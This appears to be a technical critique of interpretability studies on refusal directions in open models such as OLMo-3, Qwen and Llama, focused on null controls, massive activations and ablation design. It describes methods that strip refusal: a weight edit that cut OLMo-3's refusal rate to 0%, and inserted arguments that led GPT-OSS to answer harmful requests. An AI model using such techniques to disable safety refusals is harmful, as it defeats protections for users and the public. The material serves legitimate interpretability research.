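Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether the refusal direction lies within the moral subspace. If it lies mostly outside, refusal might make little use of the model's representations of morality. The moral subspace is the span of three directions, each a difference in means between morally loaded and neutral texts. One direction comes from short stories about everyday actions, one from fables, and one from ETHICS, a dataset that includes everyday moral judgements.

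The projection fraction measures how much of a direction lies inside the subspace. For a direction v of length one and a subspace with perpendicular unit vectors b₁, b₂ and b₃, it is

√((b₁·v)² + (b₂·v)² + (b₃·v)²)

The projection fraction is 1 if v lies in the subspace and 0 if v is perpendicular to it. For example, if the subspace is spanned by the first three axes of a four-dimensional space, v = (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) has a projection fraction of 0.6.

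The test has two reference points for interpreting a score such as 0.3. The positive control projects each moral direction onto the span of the other two. If the test works, these scores should be high, because the three directions are supposed to represent related things. The null distribution consists of the scores of random directions.

The baseline depends heavily on how the random directions are drawn. A direction drawn uniformly from 4,096 dimensions would typically have a projection fraction of √(3/4096), or about 0.03, on a three-dimensional subspace, which is too easy to exceed. A difference in means is computed from real activations, so it tends to lie where activations vary, and two such directions can overlap for that reason alone.

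Reblitz-Richardson therefore used covariance-matched random directions. To draw one, take the principal directions u₁, u₂ and so on of the model's activations, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and draw an independent normal random number zᵢ for each. Then compute

v = √λ₁ z₁u₁ + √λ₂ z₂u₂ + …

and scale v to length one. Directions along which the activations vary a lot get more weight, as they tend to in a difference in means.

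At OLMo's decision token, the moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null distribution's 95th percentile of 0.557. Directions known to represent moral content thus scored lower than many random ones, so the test would not have picked out a real moral direction at this position. A low score for the refusal direction, such as 0.3, would therefore not show that refusal lies outside the moral subspace. A score well above 0.557 would still have been evidence of overlap.

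### Why random directions score so high

The narrow channel accounts for most of the high null. Suppose the activations vary equally along m dimensions and not at all along the others, and that the moral subspace lies entirely within those m dimensions. A random direction of length one has m squared coordinates that add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. Three of them add up to 3/m on average, and the typical projection fraction is therefore √(3/m). With m = 14.7, this is

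√(3/14.7) = √0.204 ≈ 0.45

which is about the same as the scores of the moral directions.

In the main paper, Reblitz-Richardson counts this 0.45 as one of three independent estimates that agree on a channel of about 15 dimensions. The other two are the 0.557 and a null for cosines between pairs of directions, which ranges from 0.41 to 0.51. The companion preprint rejects that interpretation because the 0.45 is the size of a typical score and the 0.557 is a 95th percentile, so the two should not be equal. The 0.45 is also not an independent estimate of the dimension, because it is calculated using the participation ratio of 14.7.

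The agreement is only rough. If 14.7 equally active dimensions contained the whole moral subspace, the 95th percentile would be about 0.69. About 24 such dimensions would give 0.557. An exact match shouldn't be expected, because the real dimensions are not equally active and the subspace may lie partly outside the channel.

The control and the null are also not quite comparable. The control projects each moral direction onto the other two, while the null, as Reblitz-Richardson describes it, projects random directions onto the span of all three. Projections onto a larger subspace tend to be larger, which raises the null relative to the control. In the 24-dimensional idealisation, the 95th percentile for a two-dimensional subspace would be about 0.49. The control would still fall short, but by a much smaller margin than in the reported figures.

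The same kind of test works better away from the decision token. At OLMo's content positions, the moral directions scored between 0.52 and 0.64, well above a null of 0.26, while the refusal direction scored 0.14. This is better evidence that refusal overlaps less with the moral directions than they do with one another. But the refusal direction came from the decision token and the moral subspace came from the content positions, and that mismatch alone could lower the refusal score.

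### When a narrow position passes

The main paper treats any position with a participation ratio below 30 as unsuitable for this test. By that rule, Llama's average of 26.7 over content tokens would also be unsuitable. The companion preprint drops the fixed threshold and compares each position with the shuffle reference, with the largest ratio the sample allows, and with the content tokens of the same texts.

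Even those comparisons can be wrong. GPT-OSS's decision token is about as narrow as the others, yet the moral directions scored 0.53 there, slightly above the null's 95th percentile of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson normally requires a score to exceed the null by 0.05, and two-decimal figures are too coarse to show whether 0.53 does. Still, a rule based on the participation ratio alone would have rejected this position, even though the control did better there than random directions.

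The √(3/m) estimate is too high for this model. It predicts a typical random score of 0.56 from the raw ratio of 9.4, or 0.48 from the standardized ratio of 12.8, but the measured 95th percentile is only 0.48. Llama is a more extreme case. Reblitz-Richardson reports a covariance-matched null of 0.148 at its decision token, while a standardized ratio of 13.5 from the same experiment predicts a typical score of 0.47. If that null refers to a comparable moral subspace, most of the subspace must lie outside the directions along which Llama's activations vary. In that case, a narrow channel raises the null only if the tested subspace lies largely within it.

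This weakens Reblitz-Richardson's claim that the test is invalid at the decision token of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, since the failed control at that token is documented only for OLMo. The moral directions also scored below the null within written reasoning (0.22 against 0.40 in OLMo-3-Think, and 0.57 against 0.64 in GPT-OSS), but above it at the end of the request in the same runs (0.40 against 0.15, and 0.46 against 0.32). The control therefore fails at some positions but not others, and running it at the position in question is more reliable than inferring from a participation ratio whether the test is valid there.

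### One very large dimension

On Qwen and Llama, the covariance-matched null also fails at content positions, but there the cause is massive activations, which occur in some models. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes them as a few dimensions that are persistently large whatever the input. A common criterion, which *SignRot* (2026) attributes to Sun and colleagues, is a magnitude both above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for that token.

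A dimension that is large on every input can dominate the variance even if it varies little relative to its mean. Suppose its mean is 8,000 and its standard deviation is 1% of that, or 80. Its variance is then 6,400. A thousand ordinary dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a combined variance of 1,000, so the single large dimension has 86% of the total.

Reblitz-Richardson found that a single dimension held 59% of the variance on Qwen and 32% on Llama, while OLMo's most variable dimension held 1.4%. The raw participation ratios for these samples were 1.0 on Qwen, 1.5 on Llama and 43 on OLMo. With 59% of the variance in one dimension, Qwen's ratio could have been as high as 1/0.59², or 2.9. The measured ratio of 1.0 therefore implies that much of the remaining variance is in dimensions that rise and fall with that one.

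*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) supports part of this. It found activations as high as about 8,000 in the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance there. But it found maximum values of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, so it does not corroborate the large dimension that Reblitz-Richardson found in Llama-3.1, although Llama-3-8B is an earlier model and the tokens may have differed.

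The choice of tokens probably explains another discrepancy. In the earlier table, Qwen's content positions have ratios of 42.4 and 32.7, not 1.0. Massive activations often occur at the first token of a text, so a sample that includes this token can have a ratio near 1 while one that excludes it looks normal. For GPT-OSS, the main paper calls the content positions high-dimensional without giving a ratio, but it also reports a content sample in which one dimension has 69.9% of the variance. The raw ratio in that sample cannot be above 2.05, so the description must apply to a different sample or to standardized activations.

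### How the null saturates

Suppose there are three dimensions, with standard deviations of 80, 1 and 1. If the three random numbers are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8, the covariance-matched draw is (40, −1.2, 0.8). Scaled to length one, it becomes roughly (0.999, −0.03, 0.02). Nearly all other draws also lie almost exactly along the first axis, pointing one way or the other, so they have nearly the same projection fraction on any given subspace.

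On Qwen, the 95th percentile of the null for the moral subspace was 0.92. With the required margin of 0.05, a direction would have to score 0.97 to count as overlapping with the subspace. The 95th percentile for the cosine between two random directions was 0.995. Real directions also pointed in similar directions on Qwen, where the direction from the ETHICS dataset had a cosine of 0.90 with the pooled moral direction, compared with 0.36 on OLMo.

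Reblitz-Richardson suggests watching for null values near their ceiling, but this warning sign is easy to miss on Llama. The null for the moral subspace was only 0.36, not far above OLMo's 0.26, even though the null for pairs of directions was 0.90. If nearly all the random directions point the same way, but mostly outside the moral subspace, they will all have similarly low scores. The spread of the null, or the cosines between random directions, would be a more reliable sign of the problem than the height of the null.

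Other tools have the same weakness. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. At layer 12, separately trained sparse autoencoders shared 8% of their top 50 features. When they no longer had to represent that component, they shared 92%. At the last layer, where the component accounted for 11% of the variance, they shared 96% without any correction.

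### Two repairs that disagree

Reblitz-Richardson's main fix is to standardize the activations and recompute both the directions and the null. In the example above, all three standard deviations become 1, and the random directions no longer cluster along one axis. The participation ratio rose from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama.

The result for OLMo was the same with raw and standardized activations, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as evidence that standardizing does not create the result. But OLMo has no very large dimension, so this shows only that standardizing does little harm to a model that did not need it. This does not establish whether standardizing recovers the right answer on Qwen or Llama. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that standardizing can also flatten real differences in how much dimensions vary.

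An alternative repair leaves the remaining dimensions as they are and removes each one that has more than 5% of the variance. On Qwen, the two repairs gave opposite answers about refusal and the moral subspace:

| Repair | Refusal direction | Control directions | Refusal compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardize all dimensions | 0.20 | 0.10 | Higher |
| Remove dimensions above 5% | 0.21 | 0.45–0.55 | Lower |

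The score for refusal hardly changed, but the scores for the controls rose about fivefold, which reversed the conclusion. The two repairs also gave opposite results on Llama. A researcher who tried only one would have seen a clear result and had no sign that the other contradicted it.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the null can settle such a case and that the measurement must move to a different position or prompt format. At the decision token in a chat prompt, no dimension accounts for more than 5% of the variance, so this problem does not arise. But that token does have the narrow channel, and on OLMo the moral directions could not score above the null in that channel. For Qwen and Llama, the content tokens inside a chat prompt look more promising, provided that the known moral directions score above the null there.

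### Are refusal and moral judgement kept apart?

The main paper also compares the refusal direction with a judgement direction, the difference between mean activations before approving and disapproving judgements. Both directions come from the decision token, and their cosine was 0.10 on OLMo, 0.32 on Qwen and 0.08 on Llama. Reblitz-Richardson describes the low values as active separation, meaning that the two decisions are further apart in the model than expected by chance, but is less confident about Qwen because its result depends on standardization.

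The reason given for active separation is that each cosine is below the 95th percentile for random directions. But 95% of random pairs are also below that percentile, so unrelated directions would usually give the same result. Active separation would mean that the cosine is unusually close to zero, which should be tested against the lower end of the null distribution.

To estimate how unusual these cosines are, suppose the cosines of random pairs are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. Then 95% of them have an absolute value below 1.96σ. On OLMo the 95th percentile is 0.41, so σ is about 0.21, and a cosine of 0.10 is about half a standard deviation from zero. About 37% of random pairs would be at least that close to perpendicular.

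| Model | Cosine | 95th percentile for random pairs | Level needed for detection | Random pairs with a smaller cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.46 | about 37% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 | about 86% |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.56 | about 24% |

None of the three cosines is unusually small, and Qwen's is larger than that of most random pairs. The lowest 5% of random pairs have cosines below about 0.013 on OLMo and 0.016 on Llama.

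The test was also unlikely to detect a moderate coupling. Reblitz-Richardson counts a cosine as evidence of coupling only if it exceeds the 95th percentile by 0.05, which makes the threshold 0.46 on OLMo. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore have been reported as no detectable coupling. The main paper says there is no coupling detectable above 0.10, which makes the test sound much more sensitive than it was, because 0.10 is the measured value, not the detection limit.

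For comparison, most pairs of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions on Gemma 2 9B had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, although all the directions had nearly the same effect when added. If Gemma's null were as wide as OLMo's, some of these pairs would have counted as unrelated. Qwen's 0.32 is similarly ambiguous because it could reflect either a real but moderate overlap or the overlap that any two directions have in a narrow channel.

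In the companion preprint, Reblitz-Richardson argues that this comparison avoids the problem with the projection test because it involves two directions from the same token and no moral subspace. It does avoid the failed control, but the narrow channel widens the null for cosines just as it raises the null for projections. In 4,096 equally active dimensions, σ would be about 0.016, and a cosine of 0.10 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, so the value Reblitz-Richardson takes as evidence of separation would be strong evidence of overlap. The covariance-matched null is more realistic, and under it a cosine of 0.10 is unremarkable.

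The refusal and judgement directions appear nearly perpendicular in OLMo and Llama, and their small cosines rule out both decisions using the same direction in those models. The cosines do not show that training pushed the directions apart, or that judgement has no effect on refusal. Later layers can combine information from perpendicular directions, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that only an intervention on the model can show whether they do.

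## Two ablations of refusal with opposite results, and the choice of control

Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 in two ways, which had opposite effects on how often the model refused held-out harmful requests. Editing the weights of one layer lowered the refusal rate from 57.5% to 0%. Projecting the direction out of the activations at one layer, as in h' = h − (r·h)r, raised the rate from 62% to 78%.

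A researcher would conclude from the weight edit alone that OLMo-3 needs this direction to refuse, but might conclude from the projection alone that the direction suppresses refusal.

### Fifty changed decisions

The rise of 16 points is a net figure. Among the 100 requests, 33 went from an answer to a refusal and 17 went from a refusal to an answer:

| | Refuses after projection | Answers after projection | Total |
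|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| Answered before | 33 | 5 | 38 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

So the projection changed half of the decisions. The refusal rate alone could not show this, because a rise from 62% to 78% is compatible with anything from 16 to 60 changed decisions. If 25 requests had changed in each direction, the ablation delta would have been zero.

After the projection, OLMo refused 73% of the requests it had originally refused and 87% of those it had originally answered. The gap may be chance, but a model that still followed its original decisions would show the opposite gap. A model that ignored those decisions and refused 78 of the 100 requests at random would change about 43 decisions on average, slightly fewer than the 50 observed. The delta suggests a moderate increase in refusal, but little of the original pattern of decisions seems to have survived.

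The net rise is also less certain than the disruption. With 33 changes one way and 17 the other, a rough 95% interval for the rise runs from 2 to 30 points. The disruption is much clearer because projecting out each of five random directions changed no decisions.

General damage to the model does not explain the changes. According to Reblitz-Richardson, the new replies were coherent and matched the originals in length and repetition. But the 17 new "answers" were redirects that began with "Certainly, however". The scoring counted these as compliance, though a stricter reader might count some as refusals. The weight edit does not seem to have broken the model either, since its accuracy on 48 moral judgements rose from 75% to 79%.

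### Other differences between the two ablations

The weight edit removes only the edited layer's contribution along r, while the projection removes the whole running total. Suppose that earlier layers have contributed 3 along r and the edited layer would add 2. The weight edit keeps the total at 3 instead of 5, and the projection reduces it to 0. Later layers can write along r again in either case. The weight edit, not the projection, abolished refusal, even though it left in place whatever earlier layers had written along r about the request.

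OLMo-3 normalises the output of each attention block and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, and the normalisation multiplies each dimension by its own factor. This can give an output a component along r that it didn't have before, so the weight edit may not have fully stopped the layer from writing along r.

The two experiments also used different layers and test harnesses (the software that formats requests and scores replies). The intact model refused 57.5% of requests under one harness and 62% under the other. Reblitz-Richardson says both drew on the same set of requests, but 100 single replies cannot produce a rate of 57.5%, so the number of requests or replies presumably differed too.

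The two ablations may even have used different directions. The preprint describes the direction in one place as the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and in another as the difference between refused and answered requests. These differ for a model that answers about 40% of harmful requests.

Reblitz-Richardson treats the two ablations as different instruments and bases claims about removing refusal on the weight edit alone. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why their results are opposite. Running both edits at the same layer, with the same direction, requests and harness, would show whether the kind of edit causes the difference.

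### Where zero lies

One possible cause is the value that the projection inserts. In the earlier three-number example, r·h averaged 6.4 for refused requests and 1.4 for answered ones. Suppose this model, called A, refuses whenever r·h is above 4. Setting r·h to zero then makes it answer every request.

Now suppose that in model B the threshold and every value along r are 10 lower. Model B makes the same decisions from the same information, but zero lies above its threshold, so the same ablation makes it refuse everything.

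| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for refused requests | 6.4 | −3.6 |
| Average for answered requests | 1.4 | −8.6 |
| Refuses when r·h is above | 4 | −6 |
| After setting r·h to zero | Answers everything | Refuses everything |

The difference in means is the same in both models, because subtracting one average from the other cancels the shift. Predicting the effect of zero ablation therefore requires knowing both r and where the activations lie along it.

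Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make this point about real models. Typical activations are often far from zero, and zero need not correspond to the absence of a behaviour. They therefore measure the component along r from a reference activation h₀, and ablation returns it to the reference value:

h' = h − (r·h)r + (r·h₀)r

If h₀ is the average answered request, r·h becomes 1.4 in model A and −8.6 in model B. Both models then answer everything, so the result no longer depends on where zero lies.

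Marshall and colleagues tested ten models, and the clearest case was Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Projecting out the refusal direction made the model produce nonsense, while the method that used a reference point left its text coherent. They inspected the activations and found that plain projection was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

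Using a reference point avoids the arbitrary zero, but it doesn't make the ablation neutral. Inserting the average value from answered requests makes every request resemble, along r, one that the model would answer, which is a deliberate case of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Mean ablation is also problematic because its outcome depends on the mix of prompts. With equally many refused and answered requests, the mean in model A is 3.9, just below the threshold, and the ablated model answers everything. If 62% of the requests are refused, as in OLMo's test, the mean is 4.5 and the ablated model refuses everything.

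Li and Janson instead choose the constant that best preserves the model's original behaviour. In model A, with 62 refused and 38 answered requests, any constant above 4 changes 38 decisions and any constant below 4 changes 62. The best constant therefore changes 38 decisions, the fewest possible once the information along r is lost.

The same argument gives a bound for OLMo if some large constant value along r would make it refuse every request, much as adding the refusal direction made the models of Arditi and colleagues refuse harmless ones. Inserting that constant would change only the 38 decisions that were originally answers. Setting the value to zero changed 50, so at least 12 of those changes would be due to the value inserted and not to the information lost.

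The inserted value can also distort comparisons between parts of a model. Li and Janson ranked the components of GPT-2 small by ablation delta on their task with names, and compared the ranking with one obtained by patching from matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for the best constant.

### Why the answers were mixed

In models A and B, the decision depends only on r·h. Ablation gives r·h the same value for every request, so the decision is always the same. After ablation, OLMo still refused 78 requests and answered 22. Its decision must therefore depend on something besides the component along r at that layer, which fits the finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that several directions can control refusal. Later layers could use information in other directions to rebuild the component along r, so the result does not require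 a fully separate mechanism.

A small extension of the example produces changes both ways. Let x be the component along r and y a second influence, and suppose the model refuses when x + y is above zero:

| Request | x | y | Before | After setting x to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | Refuses | Answers |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | Answers | Refuses |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | Answers | Answers |

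Half of the decisions change, but the delta is zero. The request that becomes a refusal has a negative x, and the one that becomes an answer has a positive x. If a larger component along r always favours refusal in OLMo, the 33 new refusals should likewise have had mostly negative values along r before the ablation, and the 17 new answers mostly positive ones. Zero would then lie within the normal range of values, unlike in models A and B. The intact model's activations would be enough to check this, although the projection acted on every token position, not just the decision token, which complicates the prediction.

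### Removing the judgement direction

Reblitz-Richardson also projected out other directions at the same layer, using the same 100 requests and 120 questions about moral judgement. These included the judgement direction and a persona direction, which is the difference between texts in an assistant's voice and matched texts in a neutral voice.

| Direction removed | Refusal rate | Answer to refusal | Refusal to answer | Judgement accuracy |
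|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | – | – | 74.2% |
| Refusal | 78% | 33 | 17 | 75.0% |
| Judgement | 74% | 12 | 0 | 75.8% |
| Persona | 63% | 1 | 0 | 72.5% |
| Random (five draws) | 62% each | 0 | 0 | 73.3–75.0% |

Removing the judgement direction raised refusal by 12 points compared with removing random directions, with a 95% interval from 6 to 19. Before the experiment, Reblitz-Richardson calculated a minimum detectable effect of 14 points. A smaller effect can still be real if the data are less noisy than expected, and here all 12 changes went the same way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 12 would agree in about one in 2,000 experiments.

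The last column gives little support for the idea that moral judgement feeds into refusal and had kept the model from refusing these 12 requests. Judgement accuracy was no lower without the judgement direction, so there is no sign that the ablation disrupted judgement. Accuracy is a net figure, so gains and losses could have cancelled out, but someone would need to show that before attributing the new refusals to lost judgement.

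The other reading is that removing almost any direction in the decision channel would have a similar effect, because it would shift requests already close to being refused. The judgement and refusal directions also overlap slightly. Their cosine is 0.10, so removing a judgement component of size 10 changes the component along the refusal direction by 1. This could matter because OLMo's activations reportedly vary much more along the judgement direction than the refusal direction.

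Reblitz-Richardson does not decide between these readings and proposes checking whether the 12 requests were the closest to refusal in the intact model. The released data include the outcome for each prompt, so one could also check whether the 12 are among the 33 that became refusals when the refusal direction was removed.

Removing the persona direction changed only one decision, which counts somewhat against the second reading. But Reblitz-Richardson computed that direction from content tokens, and it may lie mostly outside the decision channel. So the main evidence that the effect is specific to judgement is the comparison with five random directions.

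### How much a random direction removes

A random direction is a useful control for an ablation only if removing it takes away about as much as the ablation does. How much it takes away depends on how the experimenter draws the direction.

Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the principal directions of the activations, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the total variance along them. These shares add up to 1. The share of the variance along a unit vector v is

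(v·u₁)²p₁ + (v·u₂)²p₂ + …

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. In d dimensions, each squared coordinate (v·uᵢ)² averages 1/d, so the expected share is

(p₁ + p₂ + …)/d = 1/d

For OLMo's 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%.

For a covariance-matched direction, the squared coordinate along uᵢ averages roughly pᵢ, so the expected share is roughly

p₁² + p₂² + … = 1/PR

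The last step is the definition of the participation ratio (PR). At OLMo's decision token, the PR is 14.7, so a covariance-matched direction captures about 1/14.7 of the variance, or 7%, which is nearly 280 times the share captured by an isotropic direction. Removing the variation along a covariance-matched direction moves a typical activation about 17 times as far as removing it along an isotropic one.

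The preprint describes the five controls only as "random unit directions", which usually means isotropic ones. If so, projecting them out removed almost nothing, and the unchanged decisions are unsurprising. The controls show that the projection software does not change replies by itself, but they provide little evidence about what removing another direction in the channel would do.

Five draws would be few even from the right distribution. If one in five channel directions raised refusal by 12 points, a sample of five would miss all of them a third of the time. In the checklist in the companion preprint, Reblitz-Richardson asks for random controls matched to the channel before any conclusion is drawn from an ablation, and this ablation does not appear to meet that standard.

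The factor of 280 applies only at the decision token, but the projection acted at every position. With the participation ratios of 40.4 and 62.8 measured for OLMo's content, the factor would be about 100 or 65, so isotropic directions would still be weak controls.

A direction's share of variance also doesn't measure the size of its effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared the 15 directions of highest variance with the 15 of highest curvature, which disrupt control over a model's behaviour. The two sets overlapped about as little as random ones, with an average cosine of 0.077. OLMo's refusal direction has low variance, yet removing it changed 50 decisions. A covariance-matched direction would usually remove more variation than the refusal direction does, so it could be too severe a control for that direction but a fair one for the judgement direction. Ideally, each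 control would remove as much variation as the direction it is compared with.

### Two controls that changed a conclusion

Reblitz-Richardson used covariance-matched directions as a control in an experiment on GPT-OSS, and the comparison overturned one of the results. The experiment inserted into the model's reasoning increasingly strong arguments that a harmful request was acceptable. With the strongest arguments, the model answered 6 of 10 requests it had otherwise refused, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. The activations also moved steadily along the refusal direction towards the side of answered requests, by about one standard deviation. This shift looked like separate evidence that the arguments acted on the refusal decision.

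Reblitz-Richardson then measured the same movement along 500 covariance-matched random directions. Along about one in five of them, the activations moved at least as far as along the refusal direction, with one-sided p-values between 0.17 and 0.23. The inserted text had changed the activations along many directions at once. Reblitz-Richardson stopped counting the movement as evidence and kept only the changed replies. An isotropic control would have been much easier to pass, because activations vary little along isotropic random directions.

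The other case is the reply inversion test on Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the harm direction flipped replies in the first run but not in the controlled repeat. The repeat used 100 items and 20 random directions, and each added vector was either half as long as the activation or equally long. For each item, Reblitz-Richardson recorded a margin, which measures the model's preference for one reply over the other. Without any addition, the margin averaged −1.8, toward the safe reply.

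The harm direction moved every margin further to the safe side, by an average of 2.1 at the lower strength and 2.6 at the higher one. The random directions pushed margins towards zero, where a small disturbance can flip a reply. At the 95th percentile, they flipped 61% of the many replies near zero at the lower strength and 83% at the higher. Counting flipped replies therefore gave the random directions the highest scores and the harm direction a score of zero, even though only the harm direction moved all the margins consistently.

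Random directions had a large effect on Llama and none on OLMo because they were added to Llama's activations and removed from OLMo's. Removing an isotropic random direction takes away only the small component that an activation already has along it, while adding one inserts a vector of whatever length the experimenter chooses. In Quemy's comparison, described earlier, equally strong pushes moved the output more in random directions than in high-variance ones.

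Isotropic controls are therefore more informative in experiments that add directions, where they remain common. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used them to test a direction for declining to answer, and found that the random directions had no systematic effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors, each with the same norm as the vector under test.

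Even there, a random direction can have an effect. When *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) added a single random direction to an OLMo model, the measured share of social events in its stories fell by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The direction under test had much larger effects. At the lower strength, the share was 23.7 points above or 17.8 points below its level with the random direction, depending on the sign of the tested direction. Because the experiment used only one random direction, it could not show how much such effects vary from one random direction to another.

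### Controls that resemble the tested direction

A control can also be too similar to what it is meant to test. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's false claims. They scaled every direction so that adding it had the same side effects on unrelated prompts, then compared this direction with three kinds of random directions, 320 of each.

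They matched side effects because additions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. For a small addition of length c along v, the change in the model's output probabilities is approximately

½c²(vᵀFv)

where F describes how sensitive those probabilities are to changes in the activation. Matching lengths makes c equal but leaves vᵀFv free to differ.

The tested direction moved the model's preference by 4.23 on average. The random directions compared as follows:

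| Random directions | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Within the eight directions of highest variance | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

Luo and colleagues made each sign-randomised direction by taking the differences between paired examples that define the tested direction, reversing the signs of a random selection, and averaging again. By their pre-registered standard, the average effect was specific relative to the isotropic and high-variance controls, but not relative to the sign-randomised ones.

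However, the sign-randomised directions often pointed close to the tested direction. All four that exceeded its effect had cosines with it of at least 0.80, and across the whole group, the effect increased closely in line with the cosine. These controls had large effects partly because they overlapped heavily with the direction they were supposed to test. Luo and colleagues kept the negative result but recommend reporting the cosines alongside it.

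Stricter controls do not always change the conclusion. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared learned directions with three kinds of control: random directions matched for length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and random directions matched for disruption on unrelated prompts. The learned directions had an average effect of 0.124, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero. Each comparison used only 20 random directions, so the paper does not treat its percentiles as a formal significance test.

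Covariance-matched directions at OLMo's decision token would have the same problem as the high-variance controls in *SteerCheck*. The channel is so narrow that one random pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.41, so some controls would overlap substantially with the refusal or judgement direction by chance. A better test of the judgement result would remove many covariance-matched directions and measure how the number of new refusals varies with each direction's cosine to the judgement direction and with the variance it removes. If refusals rose only for directions close to the judgement direction, the effect would be specific to that direction. If they rose for most directions that remove a similar amount of variance, moral judgement would not be needed to explain the 12 new refusals.

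## Ablating single heads and layers when many carry the same signal

The ablations in the previous section removed a direction from everything passing through a layer. Researchers also ablate one attention head, MLP or layer at a time to find out which parts of a model produce the refusal signal. A small delta from one of these ablations is hard to interpret when many components add to the same total, as in the earlier example with thirty features.

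### Five heads and one threshold

Suppose five heads each add 2 to the component along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total is above 5. With all five heads intact, the total is 10. Removing one head leaves 8 and removing two leaves 6, so the model still refuses. Removing three leaves 4, and the model answers. Ablating any one head therefore doesn't change whether the model refuses, even though the five heads together produce the entire signal.

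Real requests differ in how strongly they trigger refusal. Let each head add c instead of 2, with c spread evenly between 1 and 3 across a set of harmful requests:

| Heads removed | Total | Requests that become answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5c | 0% |
| One | 4c | 12.5% |
| Two | 3c | 33% |
| Three | 2c | 75% |
| Four | c | 100% |

Removing three heads has six times the effect of removing one. The 12.5% of requests that change when one head is removed are those closest to the threshold, so a single-head delta depends on how many borderline requests the test set contains. If the test set contained only strongly refused requests, the same head would have a delta of zero.

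Recording the total, which is continuous, instead of the decision avoids part of this problem, because each head then has an effect of c on every request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) measured heads this way in three fine-tuned models. Ablating the five heads most aligned with a shared refusal direction reduced the activations' component along that direction more than ablating random heads did. This links the heads to the direction but doesn't show whether any decision depends on them.

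Testing every group of components is rarely practical. One model that Li and Subramani studied has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, which form about 705,000 pairs and 279 million groups of three. In the first example above, even testing every pair would have found nothing.

### Dozens of heads and one narrow channel

Attribution estimates each component's contribution without removing anything. Because layers only add to the residual stream, its projection onto the refusal direction is a sum of contributions from the heads, the MLPs and the starting vector. Reblitz-Richardson calculated these for OLMo-3 at the decision token and ranked the heads by a score called channel-matched specificity. The preprint gives no formula for this score, but its values are close to the raw contributions. For the leading head, the contribution is 0.742 and the specificity is 0.756.

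The leading head has 11.7% of the total specificity, the top ten have 45%, and the next 57 bring the total to 80%, averaging about 0.6% each. Of the top ten, five attend mainly to the instruction token, where Reblitz-Richardson reads the harm direction, four mainly to the content of the request, and one almost entirely to template tokens.

These percentages are not shares of the net refusal signal. One of the top ten heads pushes against refusal, with a specificity of −0.142, and the top ten reach 45% only if that head is counted as +0.142. With its real sign, they would account for 40%. If the total also sums absolute values, small contributions from heads with no real role increase it, which makes the signal look more spread out than it is.

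MLPs contribute 38% of the amount added along the refusal direction. This percentage has a different denominator from the head figures, so the two cannot be added or compared directly. In Llama-3.1, the MLP share is 30%, and many heads contribute there too.

A channel with few dimensions can have any number of writers. If 67 heads each add some multiple of the same direction r, their sum is

a₁r + a₂r + … + a₆₇r = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₆₇)r

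Across requests, this sum varies only along r, so its participation ratio is 1. The ratio counts the directions in which activations vary, not the components that cause the variation. Later layers receive only the sum, so equal losses from different heads affect them in the same way.

When heads have opposite effects, ablating them together can also hide what each one does. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) scored individual heads in reasoning models and found that some promoted refusal while others suppressed it. Ablating both kinds together could leave the refusal rate unchanged.

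Reblitz-Richardson reports no ablation of individual heads in OLMo-3, so the attribution shows where the refusal signal comes from but not whether removing the leading head would change any decision. The attribution also comes from a single author's work on one model.

### Contributions that added up to three times the total

An earlier version of this attribution was wrong. The separate contributions should add up to the component present in the residual stream, but Reblitz-Richardson initially got a sum 3.05 times as large.

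The calculation had skipped the normalization that OLMo-3 applies to the output of each attention block and MLP. This operation, RMSNorm, divides a vector x by its root mean square before multiplying each dimension by a learned factor γ:

norm(x) = γx / √(mean of x²)

For example, suppose two heads output (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their sum is (3, 3), which has a root mean square of 3. With γ equal to 1, the layer adds (1, 1) to the residual stream. If r = (1, 0), projecting the raw outputs onto r gives 2 and 1, a total of 3, although the layer adds only 1 along r. Dividing each head's output by 3 gives the correct contributions, 2/3 and 1/3.

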